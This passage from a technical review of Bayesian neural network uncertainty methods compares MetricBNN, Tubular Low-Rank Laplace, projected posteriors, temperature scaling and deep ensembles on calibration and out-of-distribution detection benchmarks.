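The collected weights lie on curved paths, so the method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to map the paths to straight lines. To draw a new sample, it picks a random point on one of these lines and uses the autoencoder to convert that point back into weights. On MNIST, MetricBNN had an NLL of 0.12, compared with 1.11 for curved paths and 2.42 for the standard Laplace approximation with a GGN. On CIFAR-10, where MetricBNN varied only the last two layers of a ResNet-18, its NLL was 0.70, compared with 0.84 for curved paths.

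### Gaussians strung along a path

David's Tubular Low-Rank Laplace places many narrow Gaussians along a path through the valley. It finds the 30 steepest directions at θ* and picks a random direction perpendicular to them. It then takes short steps that way, correcting each with the gradient, and stores 40 points along the path. To draw a sample, it picks one of these points at random and adds noise only in the 30 steep directions, in an amount chosen using held-out data. The networks' batch normalization layers store average activations, so the method must recompute those averages on training images for every sample.

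The path contributed little on CIFAR-100. Adding it changed the NLL from 0.958 to 0.956 and the ECE from 0.015 to 0.016. The steep directions had turned by an average of 71 degrees by the end of the path, but recomputing them at each point barely changed the predictions and added about 89 minutes per network. When David replaced the 30 steep directions with 30 random ones, the NLL was lower but the ECE was higher for all five trained networks.

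The path mattered somewhat more after a network trained on CIFAR-100 was trained further on a small CIFAR-10 dataset. Using the whole path nearly tripled the variance of the predictions, from 0.0008 to 0.0023, while the NLL stayed about the same (0.647 against 0.649). Some of the extra variance may come from points that fit worse, because the validation loss was 0.06 higher at the end of the path than at the start. In a test on a sine curve, the paths did not stay at low training loss either.

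The CIFAR-100 results show that a method can get better probabilities on familiar images without representing the valley at all.

### Why a perfect fit is not the posterior

Methods that sample only perfect fits have the opposite error from the standard Laplace approximation, because their samples fit the training data too well. Samples from the true posterior fit the data somewhat worse than θ* does, as the analysis of normal losses showed. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that DIMS is "not a traditional approximate posterior", since it samples only the ridge where the density is highest.

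In the two-weight network, a method that samples only perfect fits gives the same output every time, so it misses the exact posterior's spread of about ±1 at x = 10. In the three-weight network, this restriction matters near the observation. At x = 1.1, the projected posterior gives a standard deviation of 0.08, while linearized Laplace, which includes the noise, gives 0.13. Farther away, at x = −1, both give 1.6.

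Ignoring the noise is therefore mostly harmless far from the data but misleading close to it. Miani and colleagues restrict their claims to data with little noise, such as clearly labeled images, and leave noisier data as an open problem. They also prove that linearized Laplace always has some variance on the training data, and they count this as underfitting, although that variance is correct when the data are noisy.

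Good predictive scores don't show which method best approximates the posterior. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is exact in principle, had a higher (worse) NLL than MetricBNN on five of the six UCI datasets and than the standard Laplace approximation on three. Either the chains were too short or the posterior itself predicts poorly under the prior used. In the second case, a closer approximation to the posterior would give worse predictions.

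### Temperature scaling and ensembles

A user who only wants reliable probabilities has simpler options. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's class scores by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the NLL on held-out data. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a probability of 98% becomes 87.5%. The method never changes the predicted class and needs no sampling. Deep ensembles take more computation because each member is trained separately, but the members can come from different parts of weight space.

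David compared both with Tubular Low-Rank Laplace on CIFAR-100, using five independently trained networks.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.096 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| Linearized Laplace, last layer | 73.9% | 1.492 | 0.368 |
| Tubular Low-Rank Laplace | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.017 |

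Temperature scaling achieved about nine tenths of the tubular method's improvement in NLL and four fifths of its improvement in ECE. On corrupted versions of the images, temperature scaling had a lower NLL than the tubular method (2.39 versus 2.46) and the same ECE. On ImageNet, both its NLL and its ECE were lower than the tubular method's. The ensemble was clearly the most accurate and had the lowest NLL on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but it needed five training runs.

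The last-layer result is partly an effect of choosing α by the evidence. When David chose α on held-out data instead, he got 10,000, which makes the Gaussian so narrow that the predictions are practically those of the trained network. Although the version with the evidence-based α had the worst probabilities on familiar images, it was the best at recognizing house numbers as unfamiliar. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.870 for temperature scaling, 0.867 for the tubular method and 0.862 for the ensemble.

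Temperature scaling is weakest when the trained network's own scores rank unfamiliar inputs wrongly. Miani and colleagues trained a network with 4 million weights on photographs of faces, leaving out people who were bald, wore eyeglasses or had a mustache. They tested whether each method's uncertainty could pick out the missing groups. The network's highest class score had an AUROC of only 0.32 for bald people, so it was more confident about them than about familiar faces. Dividing every score by the same temperature keeps the images in the same order, so the AUROC would still be 0.32.

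On the same test, a deep ensemble reached 0.71 and the projected posterior reached 0.81. For eyeglasses and mustaches, the projected posterior reached 0.75 and 0.66, and the ensemble reached 0.74 and 0.61. Linearized Laplace, with the same memory limit, came within 0.02 of the projected posterior on all three groups. Both methods keep the prior's wide variance in the kernel directions.
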